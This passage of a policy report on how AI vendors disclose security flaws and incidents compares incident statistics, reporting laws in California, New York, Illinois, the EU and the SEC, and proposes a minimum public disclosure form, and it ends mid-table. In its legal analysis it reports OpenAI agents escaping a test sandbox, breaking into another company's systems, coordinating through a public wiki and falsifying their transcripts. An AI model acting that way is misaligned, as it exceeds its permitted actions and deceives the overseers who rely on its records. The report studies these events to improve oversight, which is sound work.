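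Even a complete list of the flaws each vendor found wouldn't show whose product is safer, because one vendor may have found more by searching harder. If vendor A finds and fixes 10 of the 40 flaws in its product, and vendor B finds and fixes 20 of the 25 in its own, A's product has 30 left and B's has five. Customers care most about the flaws that remain, but nobody knows how many there are. Customers who choose vendors by counting advisories also give A a reason to publish less next year.

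Incident counts have the same weakness. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI systems and how often each use causes harm. To separate these factors, the paper examines conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and estimates how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

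| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times as many |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
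| Estimated share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | down by almost half |

By the researchers' estimates, each chatbot conversation became considerably safer and total harm rose much less than tenfold, though someone who relied on the monitor's entries might think that chatbots had become ten times as dangerous. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, and the researchers gave only a 59% probability to their conclusion that the harm per conversation fell while use grew. They could make the calculation only because OpenAI had published how many of its users had such conversations and how often its models responded badly. Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026.

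Companies seldom provide information like this about particular incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%) in those filings. The incidents came from databases that rely on media coverage. These databases miss incidents nobody reported and include a disproportionate number from large companies in the English-speaking world. A famous vendor may therefore appear less safe than an obscure one partly because more journalists write about it.

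### What could stay confidential

Vendors can give some of the missing information to the people who need it without publishing it. Customers and auditors usually have contracts with a vendor and can agree to keep details secret. Rival vendors and independent researchers mostly can't, so they depend on what is public. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the information between public and private disclosure.

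| Information | Who should receive it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Products, versions, dates, number of customers affected and what they should do | Everyone | The vendor may not know everyone affected, and these details help attackers very little |
| Which control failed and why, in general terms | Everyone, once the repair is complete | Other vendors can check for the same flaw, and researchers can classify it |
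| Which files, keys or people the flaw exposed at a particular firm | That firm | Publication would expose the firm's private business |
| Full activity logs, training records and lists of changes | An auditor, regulator or appointed investigator | They contain personal data and trade secrets |
| Results of tests on the repair | Everyone gets a summary; an auditor or regulator gets the full tests | Attackers could reuse the successful attacks |

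Private messages to customers can't replace public notices. A vendor can email the administrator of a business account, but it may have no contact details for a developer who installed a free library. And Office365ITPros and others could examine Microsoft's handling of the Copilot email bug only because copies of its notices to administrators became public.

Ezell and colleagues propose a similar division for logs. An incident report would contain the exact model version, basic information about its tools and an edited log without personal details, while the vendor would keep the full log in case investigators asked for it. This works only if the log still exists. In 2025 Anthropic kept its models' text inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt for no storage. These are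 sensible ways to protect privacy, but they can make it impossible to reconstruct how someone used a flaw that went unnoticed for five months.

Confidential reporting also does little for researchers unless the recipient publishes something from the reports. Government agencies are best placed to do this because they can demand detailed records and combine them across companies. A vendor has detailed logs of only its own products, while a public database covers many vendors but has no logs. Ezell and colleagues warn that agencies may lack the technical staff to analyse what they receive. They suggest that agencies could release part of the data or report regularly on trends. An agency that knew vendor B had found twenty flaws could include all twenty in its totals without revealing the details of any.

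## What does the law require vendors to reveal?

Government agencies can only publish trends if companies report to them, and several laws in the US and the EU now require some reports. These laws mainly cover catastrophes, attacks already under way and events that matter to investors. They usually don't cover a fixed vulnerability with no evidence of exploitation. The main exception is an EU duty to publish fixed vulnerabilities, which starts in December 2027.

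### What California's SB 53 covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

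Frontier developers have to report "critical safety incidents". The text of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
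- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

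The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or the repair, or amend the report if it learns more later, though it may. OpenAI's first statement about the Hugging Face attack, which left out the earlier warnings and the failed repair, would have contained nearly everything the report must include.

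The public doesn't see these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From 1 January 2027, it must produce an annual summary for the legislature and the governor that anonymises and combines the incidents. If companies report only two or three incidents in a year, the office may struggle to include useful details without revealing which companies were involved.

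*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES's official reporting page, links to a confidential portal where both developers and members of the public can report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

### Why SB 53 did not reach the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the frontier AI law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office told the site that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

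The first three kinds of incident clearly don't apply, because the attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, deception by a model, is less clear. In July, Arnold and Llerena examined each of its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They also thought the exception for tests probably didn't apply, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

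The exception in California's AI law covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, so a company can't avoid reporting an incident simply because it happened during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exception when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The evidence of deception became stronger after Snow spoke, when the outside investigators reported that some agents had learned to falsify their transcripts. The remaining condition is that the deception must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because the actual harm was so far from the mass injuries or damage in the statute. Snow's conclusion is therefore reasonable, although someone could argue that hundreds of agents cooperating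 in an unauthorised cyberattack do make a billion-dollar attack more likely. No court appears to have tested Snow's conclusion.

Arnold and Llerena also criticize the law more generally. A developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident indicates a greater danger, until somebody has investigated. But the law requires a report only if these conditions are met, so the government may never receive the information it needs to decide whether they were. Arnold and Llerena would require short reports on a much wider range of events, including security failures that have not yet hurt anyone, and let agencies demand details.

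Some legislators share these doubts. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Mission Local he believed that SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

### OpenAI's request and California's response

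On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI law the company had supported only after Governor Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

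That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack. It probably wouldn't cover the agents' use of a German wiki as a message board, because the wiki's pages were public. It also wouldn't cover a flaw in a finished product such as Copilot, unless the model itself broke into someone's systems.

Some observers questioned OpenAI's motives for seeking more regulation. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said expensive monitoring requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought they might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Requiring companies only to report incidents would cost them much less than also requiring continuous monitoring.

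California has since begun to revise its approach but has not changed what companies must report. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom ordered new safety rules in September, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

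In November, state officials and a group of outside experts recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and wider incident reporting. They also recommended letting the state order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are only recommendations, so if the same attack happened in early December 2026, OpenAI would probably still not have to report it to California.

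### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. They define critical safety incidents as California does, so neither would clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack. They differ from California's law mainly in their deadlines, and Illinois also requires audits.

New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, which makes it harder to gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. If the Hugging Face attack had counted as an incident, and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, when its staff found the stolen credentials, the company would have had to report it by 23 July in New York and by 4 August in California. OpenAI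 went public on 21 July, so neither deadline would have made it act sooner.

A New York report goes to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It has the same four items as a California report, with no field for the cause, and the public can't obtain it under the state's freedom of information law. Starting in 2028, the office must publish its anonymised findings in an annual report to state leaders. It can add any other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which could make its report more useful than California's.

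In November, New York's attorney general also announced a team dedicated to enforcing the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that set out the current version of the law, a large developer that fails to report an incident risks a penalty as high as $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that.

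Illinois has the same 72-hour limit and requires developers to report to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general. Its most important addition is an annual independent audit of each large developer, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the auditor must describe any material departure from the act's requirements, explain why it happened and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

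These audits could give the public some information about organisational causes. For example, an auditor might find that OpenAI broke its published incident-handling rules by not passing on the May warning, and would then have to explain the violation. But the audits check whether a company complied with the law and its own framework, so a serious control failure that broke neither might not appear in them.

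### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for AI systems in sensitive uses and for the most powerful general-purpose models.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Serious incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers usually have up to 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 interprets indirect harm broadly, and includes, for example, harm to a patient whose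 doctor relied on an AI system's mistaken analysis of a scan.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful for AI products because retraining a model could destroy the best evidence of why it failed. The authorities receive the report, but Article 73 doesn't require the provider to publish it.

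The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone the high-risk rules it depends on. Those rules would start in December 2027 for most sensitive uses and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect earlier, in August 2025. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later.

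The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories promise an initial report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and within five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. They also promise updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

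Of these regimes, only the Code clearly calls for disclosure of the control failure. The information signatories provide includes a root-cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs and other factors that contributed to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. This is level 5 on the six-level scale, but the information goes to the AI Office, not the public.

The Hugging Face attack arguably counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, since one of the models involved was already on sale. If so, OpenAI should have sent the AI Office an account of the failed safeguards, though it did not have to give California even a brief one. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to check whether OpenAI did this.

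### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers the security of ordinary hardware and software sold in the EU, so it is more relevant than the AI laws to the flaws in Copilot and Claude Code. It already requires vendors to report to authorities, but its requirement to publish information about fixed vulnerabilities is not yet in force.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. The reports go through a shared platform to a national computer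 security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor is using it, so a researcher's private report wouldn't normally be enough. It is unclear whether an AI agent that attacks a system without being told to would count as a malicious actor. A severe incident is one that harms, or could harm, a product's security functions, the confidentiality of its data or the integrity of the system. The reporting duty also covers older products still on the EU market, and flaws in other companies' components once the manufacturer confirms that its own product is affected.

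For a severe incident, the final report must include the type of threat or the root cause that probably triggered it. Because of the "or", manufacturers have some room to describe the attack and leave out their own mistake. For an exploited vulnerability, the report must describe the flaw and the fix, but the act doesn't specifically require a root cause.

The public doesn't receive these reports, but manufacturers must inform affected users about the vulnerability or incident and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If a manufacturer doesn't do this in time, the national response teams can inform users instead.

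The publication duty is in Annex I, Part II, point 4, and starts on 11 December 2027 with the rest of the act's security requirements. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the vulnerability, the affected product, the impact and severity, and information to help users fix the problem. The duty applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw. In justified cases, the manufacturer may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update.

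The act doesn't define "description". A manufacturer could probably comply by writing that the flaw was a missing permission check, which is level 4 on the six-level scale. A broader reading would also require the manufacturer to name the access rule that failed. The narrower reading seems more likely, because the act mentions root causes in its rules on incident reports but not in point 4. Point 4 doesn't require the dates of the exposure, the number of customers affected or evidence that the repair works.

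The act's coverage of hosted AI services is less clear. It applies to products and to any remote data processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A coding agent that customers install is a product, and the model it uses on the vendor's servers probably counts as remote processing. A chatbot used only through a web browser is generally a service, which the act doesn't cover. A vendor could therefore have to publish a flaw in its phone app but not a similar one in its website.

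Older versions will be mostly exempt from the publication duty. NCSC Ireland explains that products placed on the market before December 2027 don't have to meet the design rules, but the reporting duty still applies to them. If the manufacturer substantially modifies such a product after that date, the new requirements apply to it.

### US securities rules

US securities rules, which exist to protect investors, can require a company to describe an incident publicly. Companies listed on US stock exchanges announce important events on Form 8-K. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the form has required them to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

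The filing has to describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the company, but it doesn't have to give the root cause. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dropped a proposal to make companies disclose whether they had remedied the incident. Companies can also leave out technical details about their systems, vulnerabilities or planned response that would hinder their response or repairs, but they can't mislead investors about what happened.

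In October 2024, the SEC penalised four technology companies for misleading accounts of breaches linked to the compromise of SolarWinds, a maker of network software:

| Company | Penalty | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | It described the risk of a breach as hypothetical, although it knew of two intrusions in which attackers had stolen gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | It said attackers had accessed a limited number of emails, although it knew they had also accessed at least 145 shared files |
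| Check Point | $995,000 | It described the intrusion and its risks only in generic terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | It left out what kind of code the attackers had stolen and how many encrypted credentials they had accessed |

All four settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC penalised them for making a breach sound smaller than they knew it was. Any listed vendor that announces a flaw affected only "a subset" of customers runs a similar risk. But two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that the SEC had penalised companies for omitting details that investors didn't need. In November 2025, the SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds. Vendors may reasonably conclude that the risk of a penalty for a vague statement has fallen.

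### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Who receives the report | Must the vendor give the cause? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in emergencies | No | Only in anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
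| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority in emergencies | No | Only in anonymised annual summaries from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Emergency management agency and attorney general; an appropriate authority in emergencies | No | Redacted compliance audits from 2028 |
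| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk AI system | 2 to 15 days | National authority | The provider must investigate | No duty to publish |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, then updates and a final report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, including failed safeguards | No duty to publish |
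| EU CRA, reporting | Active exploitation or a severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and ENISA | For severe incidents, the threat or root cause | Affected users get a notice |
| EU CRA, publication, from December 2027 | A security update for a vulnerability | Once the update is available, with limited delays | The public | A description, probably not the control failure | Yes |
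| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after deciding it is material | SEC | No | Yes |

### The Copilot and Claude Code cases under these laws

None of these rules appears to have required Microsoft or Anthropic to publish more than they did about the Copilot email bug, the gap in Copilot's audit log or the two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. Some were not yet in force, but most would not apply even if the same flaws appeared today.

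The three state laws are the easiest to rule out because nobody died or was injured, none of the flaws threatened a catastrophe, and no model deceived its developer. SB 53 is about dangerous models, and these flaws were mistakes in the ordinary code around a model. The EU AI Act is a poor fit for the same reason. Summarising office email and writing code are not normally high-risk uses, and there is no public evidence of the serious harm that would trigger a report under Article 73 or the Code of Practice.

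The securities rules would not have helped either. Anthropic was not a listed company when the sandbox flaws were open. Microsoft is listed, but an email bug with no known theft is very unlikely to be material to a company of its size. A listed customer of Microsoft could still have had a duty to file, because Item 1.05 also covers incidents on systems that a company uses but doesn't own. If an attacker had exploited the audit log gap to steal that customer's most valuable files, the customer would have had to use the log to judge how serious the theft was, and Microsoft had not told customers that the log was unreliable.

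The CRA's reporting duty is less clear-cut. Neither Guan nor Anthropic reported an actual attack on Claude Code's users, so the sandbox flaws would probably not count as actively exploited. The Copilot email bug might count as a severe incident because a security control failed for weeks. Microsoft could argue that the bug gave nobody new access, or that Copilot Chat is a separate hosted service rather than part of a product. If both arguments failed, Microsoft would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. It actually notified administrators 13 days after the first customer reports.

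The publication duty would make the clearest difference to Claude Code, which customers install on their own machines. If Anthropic fixed the same sandbox flaws in a version released after 11 December 2027, it would have to publish a description of each flaw, its impact and its severity, with enough information for users to identify the affected product. A CVE that named only the sandbox-runtime library would probably not be enough, so users would get almost exactly the notice that Guan asked for. However, Anthropic would still not have to explain why its tests had failed to catch that an empty list switched the filter off.

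The duty is less certain to cover Copilot. Microsoft repaired the audit log flaw on its own servers. Even if Copilot falls within the act, lawyers could disagree about whether this counts as a security update that the company has "made available". Microsoft could also argue that the email bug was not a vulnerability, since an attacker had no obvious way to exploit it.

Prompt injection raises a similar difficulty because the duty to publish begins when an update is available, and a vendor may never have a complete fix. A vendor that releases an update blocking one form of the attack should probably publish a notice for that update. But it may be able to avoid the duty if it treats the weakness as a known limitation of language models and only changes its documentation, as Anthropic did after Guan's report on coding agents.

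Privacy law can require vendors to disclose more when a flaw exposes personal data. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's guide *CRA reporting obligations* notes that most manufacturers covered by the CRA are also covered by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and that the two laws have different thresholds for reporting and different recipients for the reports. The Copilot email bug probably would not have counted as a data breach under the GDPR if Microsoft is right that users saw only their own messages.

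If the firm using the invented office assistant were in the EU, the GDPR's breach-notification rules would apply because a clerk saw colleagues' salaries. The vendor would have to tell the firm without undue delay, and the firm would normally have 72 hours to notify its data protection authority. The notice would describe the breach, the approximate number of people affected, the likely consequences and the measures taken. The administrator could therefore expect the vendor's help finding out whose salaries the clerk had seen, but the GDPR doesn't expressly require the vendor to explain why the payroll rule had failed.

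## What would a workable disclosure norm contain?

No current law requires vendors to tell the public which control failed, and the EU's upcoming publication requirement probably won't either. Vendors could still disclose this voluntarily, which is how CVEs and coordinated disclosure became normal practice. Several groups have designed standard forms for reporting AI flaws and incidents. These would give vendors and authorities better information, but they mostly don't cover what a vendor then publishes.

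### Proposals for better reports

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that writers on AI governance generally support incident reporting but propose systems that differ in design and purpose and sometimes conflict.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by a large group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre, proposes a standard report for outsiders who find flaws in general-purpose AI. It also calls for company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and for a shared system that passes each report to every company affected. With such a system, Guan could have sent one report about coding agents to Anthropic, Google and GitHub instead of approaching each separately. But none of the three would have had to tell its users any more than it did.

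FLARE-AI, which many of the same researchers built, is an attempt at that shared system. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. Developers, for example, need to know the model's version and whether the reporter used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the existing forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

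FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Three yes-or-no questions at the start determine which fields appear. One asks about child sexual abuse material and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The system produces a machine-readable file, which reporters can keep or send to developers, agencies and databases of their choice.

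This would mainly change the information vendors receive. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Nine of the 12 systems had some route to public disclosure, including those of Anthropic and Google, but neither company issued an advisory after Guan's report. There is no evidence yet on whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

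Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for reports to an outside body such as a regulator. The person reporting marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and dates and damage as known, estimated or unknown. The template also separates what the system visibly did from what may have caused it. This suits AI failures because a vendor can describe the behaviour on the first day but may need months to explain it.

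The template has a field for relevant safeguards but none for the repair or how it was tested. The closest field is the incident's end date, which Sidhu and colleagues define as when the system returned to normal functioning. A vendor could enter that date in good faith after blocking only one attack route.

The OECD's framework is meant to let countries compare incidents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, reduced 88 possible criteria from four existing systems to 29, of which seven are mandatory:

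- a title
- a description
- the AI system's connection to the incident
- information about the person reporting
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

The date, the product's name and the company responsible are all optional in the framework, so a report can be complete without them. That is sensible for members of the public, who may not know which model a bank's chatbot uses, but a vendor knows these details and should include them. The framework also has an optional field for action taken, intended for people from the organisation that developed or deployed the system. Perset and colleagues expect some authorities will want to make more of the criteria mandatory.

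### Announcing a flaw before explaining it

Google's Project Zero has tried partial disclosure before a fix exists. Willis (2025) announced that from 29 July 2025 the team would publish four facts within about a week of reporting a flaw: who received the report, which product it concerns, when it was sent and when the deadline expires. The team withholds all technical details until later.

The main purpose of a disclosure norm is to help companies that build on other companies' software. Suppose a chip maker fixes a flaw in its driver, the software that lets a phone use the chip. Phone makers then have to add the new driver to their own updates, and may not know the fix is urgent. Willis argues that for the phone's owner, the flaw is fixed only once the update is on the phone. Fixes for AI products can also take time to reach users. Anthropic fixed the first sandbox flaw in its reusable library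 two days before Claude Code's users got the fix, and other companies using the library may have taken longer.

Google Project Zero's public list of these reports, *Reporting Transparency*, shows how early notice can reveal missed deadlines. On 3 November 2026, the list for that year had 44 open reports, 57 closed ones and six that had passed the deadline without a fix. Five of those six concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, and two of the five dated from 17 March. The policy is more credible because anyone can see that Google has missed its own team's deadline. The list is much less informative about whether fixes reach people. The first date on which a user's device is known to have been protected is listed as "unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports.

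One objection to early notice is that it tells attackers where to look. Willis replied in 2025 that the team would publish nothing that materially helps anyone find the flaw. That reply is weaker now because Madhavapeddy's AI agent needed only a rough idea of a problem to find several flaws in a web library. An entry such as "Apple, Image Codecs" also gives a rough idea, though it covers far more code. Project Zero has continued the trial for more than 15 months, so it has presumably not seen serious harm, but it would be hard to tell whether an attacker had used the list.

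Early notice is worthwhile, when help to defenders is weighed against help to attackers, if someone other than the vendor can act on it. Phone makers can ask for the new driver, but customers of a hosted chatbot can only wait, unless they can switch off the affected feature. Willis accepts that the policy may create "unwelcome noise" for vendors whose products nobody else builds on. He thinks having a simple rule justifies the noise, because such vendors are a minority in Project Zero's reports. Flaws that only the vendor can fix are probably more common in hosted AI services. An AI company should therefore announce a flaw early if customers can protect themselves, for example by disconnecting a folder, and can otherwise reasonably wait for the repair.

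### Pairing a private report with a public summary

A vendor could also write a full report for an outside body that keeps it confidential, and a shorter one for everyone else. US aviation has used a version of this since the 1970s. Pilots and air traffic controllers send accounts of near misses to NASA, which publishes many of them after removing identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. People are more willing to admit mistakes to NASA because it doesn't regulate them.

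Anonymous accounts would help AI researchers but not customers, who need to know which product failed. So a public summary would have to name the vendor and the product, while a private report could include logs, staff interviews and successful attacks.

The summary may be more flattering than the full report. Microsoft, for example, left its explanation of the Exchange Online key theft on its website for months after privately admitting that it had no evidence for that explanation. Whoever receives the private report should therefore compare it with the summary, and be free to say publicly if the summary is misleading.

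Vendors will also worry that either document could be used as evidence in court. That risk is real, but they can state facts in a summary without judging whether anyone was careless. In the invented case of the office assistant, the vendor could write that "folder permissions did not apply to the search index", which a plaintiff's lawyers would probably find out anyway, and leave out "our engineers should have tested this".

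Legislators could reduce the risk further. In the US, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although its investigators' factual findings are generally usable. A similar rule for AI investigations would encourage companies to cooperate without depriving injured people of the facts. Until such a rule exists, a small vendor facing a large claim might reasonably get legal advice before it explains the control failure. It should still publish the dates and the exposure immediately, because customers need those to limit the damage.

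### A minimum public statement

The form below is this report's synthesis, and no vendor or standards body uses it. Most of its fields come from the proposals above. The fields for testing and remaining risk come from the cases where "fixed" meant less than customers might have thought.

| Field | What the vendor states | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Product and dates | The product, affected versions or settings, and when the exposure began and ended | Sidhu and colleagues' start, detection and end dates |
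| Exposure | What data or actions were exposed, how many customers were affected, and any known misuse | The harm and impact fields in both incident forms |
| Control that failed | The safeguard customers relied on, and how it fell short | Sidhu and colleagues' field for relevant safeguards |
| Cause | The technical and organisational cause, or "not yet known" | Sidhu and colleagues' contributing factors, with "unknown" as an option |
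| What changed | The repair, and whether it removed the cause or blocked one route | The OECD's optional field for action taken |
| How the vendor tested it | Who tried to defeat the repair, how many attempts they had, and whether they could adapt | The outside tests of ChatGPT and Grok |
| What remains | Known weaknesses, how often attacks still succeed, and what customers should do | The National Cyber Security Centre's advice on residual risk |
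| Next update | A date, or "final" | Sidhu and colleagues' follow-up and final reports |

A statement with all eight fields can be short. The vendor of the invented office assistant might write:

> From 3 February to 19 March, document search in the business edition let some staff see text from restricted folders. We have contacted all 41 affected firms. Folder permissions did not apply to the search index, and we do not yet know why our release tests missed this. Search now drops restricted text before the model receives it. We tried 2,001 requests against restricted folders, and none returned restricted text. An outside firm will now try to get around the fix. Earlier answers may remain in chat histories, which administrators can delete. Our next update will be on 17 April.

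This takes about 90 words and gives an attacker very little, because the vendor has completed the repair on its own servers. If the vendor had only filtered the assistant's output, it could leave out the reference to the search index while its engineers rebuilt the index, but it would have to say that it had blocked one route and was still working on the cause.

A vendor could also fill in every field and reveal almost nothing. It might write that "a safeguard" failed because of "a code issue" and that the repair passed "extensive validation". One way to judge an answer is by what it rules out. "A code issue" rules out very little, whereas "Folder permissions did not apply to the search index" rules out a mistake by the language model and gives other vendors something to check in their own products. A figure such as 2,001 requests is more useful than "extensive" because readers can work out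 how much confidence it justifies.

The form's wording can also help. Sidhu and colleagues recommend replacing a vague question about likely causes with a list of factors to consider, such as the data, the model, how people used the system and governance failures. A vendor that has to address each factor will find it harder to answer only "a code issue".

"Not yet known" could become another empty answer, so the vendor should use it only with a date for the next update. Admitting that the answer is not yet known is still much better than guessing, as Microsoft did in its first explanation of the stolen key.

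No disclosure form can stop a vendor from giving a specific explanation that is wrong. Only someone with access to the vendor's records can tell whether a detailed explanation is true.

### When to publish each part

Some vendors already publish explanations in stages after an outage. Microsoft's *After an incident*, a guide for users of its Azure cloud platform, says the company will generally publish a preliminary review of the largest incidents within 72 hours of bringing them under control and a final review within 14 days. Microsoft's *Service health and continuity*, as it stood in 2024, set shorter targets for broad disruptions to Microsoft 365, with 48 hours for the preliminary review and five business days for the final one.

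The timetable below, also a synthesis, is slower than that, because a vendor may have to search for variants of a vulnerability as well as fix it before explaining it.

| Deadline | What the vendor publishes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
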